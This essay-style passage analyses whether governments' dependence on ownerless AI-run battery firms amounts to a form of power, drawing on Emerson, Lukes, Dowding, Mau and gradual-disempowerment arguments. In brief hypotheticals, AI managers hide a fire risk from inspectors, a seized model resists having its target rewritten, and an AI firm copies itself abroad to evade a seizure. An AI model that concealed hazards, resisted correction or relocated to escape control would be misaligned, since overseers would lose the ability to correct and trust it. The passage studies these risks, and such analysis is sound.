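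An overfished fishery meets the three conditions better than either selection or poor work. Suppose a stretch of sea can hold 100,000 tonnes of cod, and the stock grows each year by

0.4 × stock × (1 − stock / 100,000)

At 50,000 tonnes, the cod stock grows by 10,000 tonnes a year, so boats can catch that amount each year indefinitely. If the government raises the catch limit to 12,000 tonnes, the stock falls to about 24,000 tonnes after ten years and collapses in the fourteenth. Officials can track the decline if they count the fish, and they can reverse it. After ten years, however, returning to the old limit would not be enough, because the remaining cod add only about 7,300 tonnes a year. A limit of 5,000 tonnes would restore the stock in about seven years.

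A government that needs fish therefore has to limit how much it lets boats catch, much as a government that needs investment has to limit its taxes. A government could win investors back by promising to lower a tax next year, or by offering them something else they want, such as cheaper electricity. Promises and offers have no effect on cod, which recover only when boats catch less.

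## Whether dependence on AI is a different kind of constraint

A government that needs cod has to limit the catch, but few people would say that cod have power over it. Many more would say that a shareholder who cancels a production line because of a tax has power over the government. An ownerless AI firm falls somewhere between the two. A government may badly need the batteries the firm makes, but nobody has a right to the firm's profits, and its managers may never ask the government for anything.

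Political theorists disagree about whether a constraint that nobody imposes is a form of power. The question matters in practice because a government can bargain with people who have power over it, or try to remove them, but it can do neither when no such people exist.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person simply has. The same person can dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so the sociologist placed power in the relationship instead:

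power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and shrinks if B can get it elsewhere without giving up too much. Power in this sense is a potential, which other people can observe only when A demands something that B would rather refuse.

If the battery factory makes 80 percent of a country's batteries and other suppliers would need two years to replace that supply, then by Emerson's definition the factory has a great deal of power over the government, whether or not it has a shareholder. That power goes unused if the factory's AI managers never demand anything. Emerson was writing about people and groups, who can grant or refuse what others want. Cod can't refuse, but an AI manager could stop making batteries, even if its current target gives it no reason to.

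Emerson listed four ways to make an unequal relationship more equal. The government could manage with fewer batteries, perhaps by storing energy in reservoirs, or it could find other suppliers. It could make the factory more dependent on the government, for instance by becoming its main source of electricity. Or it could take away the factory's alternatives by agreeing with neighbouring countries that none of them will offer it a lower tax.

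A government short of cod can use only the first two, by getting people to eat less fish or by importing it. The others work only if the other side needs something. Most AI managers would need something, because even one that cares only about the number of batteries produced needs land, lithium and electricity. The government would then have some power over the factory too.

Emerson also described how the weaker side can cope without reducing the inequality, by changing its values so that giving way hurts less. Ministers who can't risk a higher tax on AI firms might come to believe that a low tax is good policy. They would feel less constrained but be just as vulnerable to the next demand.

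### Whether anyone could have acted otherwise

The sociologist Steven Lukes ties power to responsibility. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012), a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, he argues that people have power only if they could have acted otherwise. They don't have to intend the result. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) gives the example of investors whose decisions put strangers out of work. The battery shareholder therefore has power over the government even without ever thinking about politics.

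The dialogue takes its title from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says his orders come from the bank, which has orders from the East to make the land show a profit. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," he says. A minister trying to find out who is responsible for an ownerless factory's decisions could have the same difficulty. The AI manager follows its target, the founder who chose the target has resigned, and the developer that trained the AI has no say in the business.

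Lukes would probably look for people who could still change the outcome. He points out that, in politics, officials can be responsible for solving a problem they did nothing to cause. Legislators who could change the law on ownerless companies would be responsible in this way, and a developer that could retrain the manager might be too.

Lukes also worries that powerful people will blame "the system" to escape responsibility. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution, state and local officials were the first responders. But a sheriff in Michigan sent food, water and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for formal requests. Officials were limited by their beliefs about what they were allowed to do, as well as by the law. A minister who says that the country can't afford to regulate its AI firms may be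 right, or may be avoiding a difficult decision.

Hayward thinks a constraint can be a form of power even if nobody is to blame for it, provided people created it and could change it. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the US Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American homes. Less than 2 percent of those mortgages went to African Americans. The agency no longer discriminates, but white homeowners who bought in segregated suburbs acquired an interest in protecting their property values. That interest and the way American cities divide up local government help keep the old pattern of segregation in place.

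The target of an ownerless firm could also outlast the people who chose it. By Hayward's standard, the limits it put on the government would be a form of power, because people wrote the target and could replace it. The rate at which cod reproduce would not count as power, because nobody chose it.

### Power or luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding argues that people often mistake luck for power. In Dowding's terms, people are lucky if they get what they want without having to act, and "systematically lucky" if the way society works keeps giving it to them. Capitalists are an example. A government that faces an election every few years can't risk the disruption of moving to socialism, so capitalists are safe from it without doing anything.

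Dowding accepts that capitalists may be powerful as well as lucky. Under his test, which Lukes and Haglund quote, powerful people can respond when someone challenges their interests, whereas people who are merely lucky can't.

The battery shareholder passes this test by cancelling the second production line. The ownerless factory fails it if it can build only at home, because its managers reinvest everything whatever the tax. If officials keep the tax low because they want the factory to grow quickly, the factory is lucky. But if its managers can build abroad, they can respond to the tax, so the factory has power even without an owner.

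Lukes and Haglund reply that calling such an advantage luck explains nothing. Countries with a social democratic history, such as those in Scandinavia, distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, so political choices must affect how much power capitalists have. Brian Barry argues instead, in *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002), that the reasons for denying that owners of capital have power over governments would equally show that voters have no power over governments and consumers have no power over producers.

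Barry's comparison with consumers is persuasive for AI managers that can choose between countries. Manufacturers have to please shoppers, even though shoppers who switch to a cheaper battery aren't trying to discipline its rivals. Governments would likewise have to please managers that build wherever their firm grows fastest. The comparison doesn't apply to a factory that behaves the same way whatever the government does, because consumers have power over producers only if they can stop buying.

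### Compulsion by the market

Some Marxists would readily accept that a constraint can exist without anyone imposing it. The title of Mau's *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (2021) comes from Karl Marx's phrase for the pressure that keeps people working for wages once open violence is no longer necessary. Violence works on people's bodies and ideology on their beliefs, while economic power works on their surroundings, so that they have to comply in order to live.

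Mau calls this power impersonal for several reasons. It belongs to the logic of making a profit and not to any person or group. Workers can leave a particular employer but not employers as a whole. Nobody in particular is responsible when market prices change. Capitalists are subject to this power too, because a firm that falls behind its competitors goes bankrupt. According to *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, capitalists have economic power only as what Marx calls "personifications" of capital.

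If owners only ever passed on market pressure, replacing them with AI managers changes little. An ownerless factory can still go bankrupt, as in the battery levy example. But the market would do little to constrain a factory that had no competitors or that the state would always rescue.

Mau's theory also assumes that most people have to sell their labour to live, and that firms need to buy it. If AI systems did all the work, people would still have no land or machines of their own, but no employer would need their labour. Their income would depend on whoever distributed what the AI systems produced, probably the government.

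### Governments that need their citizens less

So far, the question has been whether an AI firm has power over the government. But a government might be constrained simply because it can't do without AI, even if no AI system would ever withdraw. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence would also change how governments treat their citizens.

Governments have looked after people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Even dictatorships had reasons to educate their workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages. AI-run surveillance and weapons could replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Elections might continue, but a government would lose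 less by ignoring voters.

Suppose a government collects €60 billion a year in taxes on wages. A month-long general strike costs it €5 billion. If AI has replaced most workers and the taxes bring in only €6 billion a year, the same strike costs €0.5 billion, and the AI-run factories keep producing throughout.

No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Firms and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if people lived on payments funded by taxes on AI firms, they would lose the influence that taxpayers have, and the government would gain influence over them. That is a problem for Korinek and Lockwood's model, in which people live entirely on the revenue from such a tax. The model shows how much a government that cares about its citizens should collect, but it gives no reason why the government would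 continue to care about them.

In the classic theory, a government has to keep investors content and needs the support of voters. Removing the investing owner might free the government from investors. If AI also replaced workers, the government would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

### The comparison with oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that live on AI profits with "rentier states", which get much of their income from outside, usually by selling oil. Rentier states need little tax from their citizens and can use this income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison and conclude that governments should set up AI taxes soon, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

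The comparison with oil is weaker than it appears because in most oil-exporting countries, the state owns the oil in the ground and often the company that pumps it. The government is then the investing owner and can decide how much to produce. A government that only taxes AI firms is in a weaker position because it relies on production it doesn't control.

Most of an oil exporter's buyers live abroad, so it can sell just as much oil if its own citizens are poor. A battery factory that sells to people at home needs them to have money. If they lost their wages, the government would have to provide them with an income or the factory's sales would fall. That gives the government a reason to look after its citizens as customers, which an oil exporter lacks. The reason would disappear if AI firms sold mainly to foreigners or to each other, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could come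 to account for most economic activity.

Oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it out, but Irwin and colleagues point out that AI firms can transfer digital assets to related companies in low-tax countries. The most advanced chips are also concentrated in a few rich countries. Many governments would therefore be more like oil importers, which need the product but receive none of the profits.

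To help such countries, Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI where people use it. The tax would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that developers bill by. At a rate of 10 percent, a dollar's worth of tokens would raise 10 cents for the buyer's government. But the tax would cover only final consumption, so it would raise nothing from the AI that manages a battery factory.

Oil money doesn't always make governments neglect their citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. The experience of oil states makes it plausible that a government will listen less to people whose taxes it doesn't need. But because oil has no interests, that experience gives no reason to expect the government to serve the interests of AI systems instead.

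### Dependence that grows by itself

The need for AI could grow even if no AI system tried to make itself indispensable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI-run businesses to become so fast and complicated that only more AI can manage them, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching the AI off would then do as much damage as switching off the power grid. Armies would face the same problem, because a country that gave up military AI would be no match for one that kept it. A series of sensible decisions to rely on AI a little more could therefore lead to a result that nobody would have chosen.

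Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning skills before AI can replace them. A student who expects AI to run factories in ten years has little reason to train as a factory manager today. When people skip this training, their country comes to depend on AI sooner.

Suppose a country has 20 battery factories and 1,000 people who could run them without AI, with 50 needed per factory. If 5 percent of the remaining people retire each year and nobody replaces them, 358 are left after 20 years. By then the country has 40 factories, and if the AI managers stopped working, people could run only seven of the 40.

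Depending on AI managers would prevent different policies than depending on investors does. Suppose inspectors find AI managers hiding a fire risk in the country's battery factories, and the government wants to suspend them all for six months while developers correct the fault. When the managers were first introduced, people could have kept every factory open. Twenty years later, the suspension would cut the country's battery output by more than four-fifths for half a year, so the government might decide to accept the risk. It could still tax the factories' profits heavily if their managers had no way to build elsewhere. A government that depended on human investors could suspend an AI manager fairly easily but would have trouble raising the tax.

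Tax concessions would also have different effects. When a government cuts taxes for investors, they start building again, which solves its problem for the moment. Cutting taxes on ownerless factories would leave them more money to expand, so the country would end up with more factories that people can't run.

A country could depend heavily on AI without depending on any particular AI system. Emerson's definition takes alternatives into account, so no single developer would have much power over a government that could replace every battery factory's manager with another developer's model the next day. The government would be like the workers in Mau's account, who can leave any employer but can't do without one. Being able to switch models would no longer protect it if the available models shared a fault or acted together.

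Governments could act to prevent what Hendrycks and colleagues predict. In the example above, training 50 people a year would keep the number of skilled staff at 1,000, enough to run 20 factories. Staffing all 40 would take 2,000. The government would pay people to practise work that machines normally did better, much as it pays for an army in peacetime. A factory that paid for this itself would have higher costs than its competitors, so the government would probably have to fund the training or require it of every factory.

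### Seizing an AI-run factory

A government that resented either constraint might take over the factory. Suppose the battery factory earns €20 million a year, and the government collects €5 million of that through a 25 percent profit tax. If the government seized the factory and nothing else changed, it would also get the other €15 million each year.

If the factory had a shareholder, seizing it would make other owners wonder whether the government would take their factories next. At this tax rate, a new production line returns 7.5 percent, compared with the 7 percent its owner could get abroad. A chance of seizure of about one in 200 each year would wipe out the difference. Suppose other owners had planned to spend €200 million a year on such lines and now stop. The government loses €5 million in yearly tax revenue after one year, €10 million after two and €15 million after three. By then,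 it is losing as much each year as it gained from the seizure, and the country is also without the batteries that the new lines would have made.

Seizing an ownerless factory doesn't take anyone's savings, though a bank that had lent to the factory would want to know whether the government would repay the loan. Neither the seizure nor a law letting ministers set AI managers' targets would frighten many owners if most production were already ownerless.

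The AI managers of other ownerless factories might also react, depending on their targets. A manager whose target was to grow its own firm would have as much reason as a shareholder to build the next factory abroad. If its target was to supply the country with batteries, it would have no reason to oppose a state-owned factory that kept making them.

The government would also have to keep the factory running. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and the major Western oil companies refused to buy the oil. Exports almost stopped until after the coup of 1953. AI managers wouldn't leave as the technicians did, but the model may run on a foreign developer's computers abroad. The developer could then shut down the factory by cutting off access.

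To avoid this, the government would need its own copy of the model, or another model that could do the job, and enough computers to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them on. A government with few chips might be able to seize every factory in the country but run only a few of them.

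A government that seized an AI-run factory would also need skilled people to connect the model to the machines and check its work. The seized model could provide some of this expertise, since it would already contain information about how the factory runs, whereas human managers who quit take much of their knowledge with them. But officials would have to trust the model's advice, even though it might resist attempts to rewrite its target.

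Other countries could also stop the factory by refusing to supply it. Mau quotes the writer Jasper Bernes, who argues that production is now so linked around the world that taking it over would require "an immediately global seizure". That overstates the problem for a single factory, since its operators can often find another supplier. But a government that seized a factory and then needed foreign lithium or chips would again have to worry about what private investors thought, this time in other countries.

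If the seizure goes perfectly, the government receives all the profits and can order the second production line whenever it likes. It no longer depends on the investor, but it still depends on the AI manager, because it can't switch the manager off without losing the batteries.

### If the firm can relocate first

Parliaments usually debate a nationalisation before it happens. During six months of debate, an ownerless firm could move its cash abroad, start building a factory there and delete its AI manager from the computers at home. A firm that had copied itself into many companies might need only minutes to move everything except the machines. The government would then take over a factory without its manager or its cash.

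This would be an anticipation effect, probably a stronger one than a tax rise would cause, because a firm can still earn something at home after a tax rise but has nothing left there after a seizure. As with taxes, a surprise seizure might work only once, because other firms that could move would then keep their money and AI managers abroad from the start.

A government that wanted these firms to build at home would have to convince them their assets were safe, as it would with human investors or AI owners. Firms with no owners would then practise conditional withholding, provided their managers' targets gave them a reason to avoid seizure.

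A government could try to keep an AI-run factory operating after its firm left by licensing the factory only if the firm gave a public body a working copy of the AI manager. Some firms might refuse and build in a country without such a rule, so the government would have to decide how much investment it was willing to lose to depend less on the firms that stayed.

### How the two constraints compare

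| Question | Investor pressure | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can relax it? | Investors, by accepting a lower return, or governments that agree not to compete for their money | The government, slowly, by training people and finding alternatives to AI |
| Do concessions help? | Yes, if they raise the expected return enough for investors to build again | Usually not, since they can lead to more AI-run production and deeper dependence |
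| Does replacing the operator help? | Not if the new manager answers to the same owner, and seizing the factory can frighten other owners | It can remove a faulty or hostile AI system, but the country still needs another one |
| Whose interests does it serve? | Mainly those of owners, and sometimes those of workers whose jobs depend on investment | Those of whoever sets the AI's target or controls the AI, and possibly nobody's |
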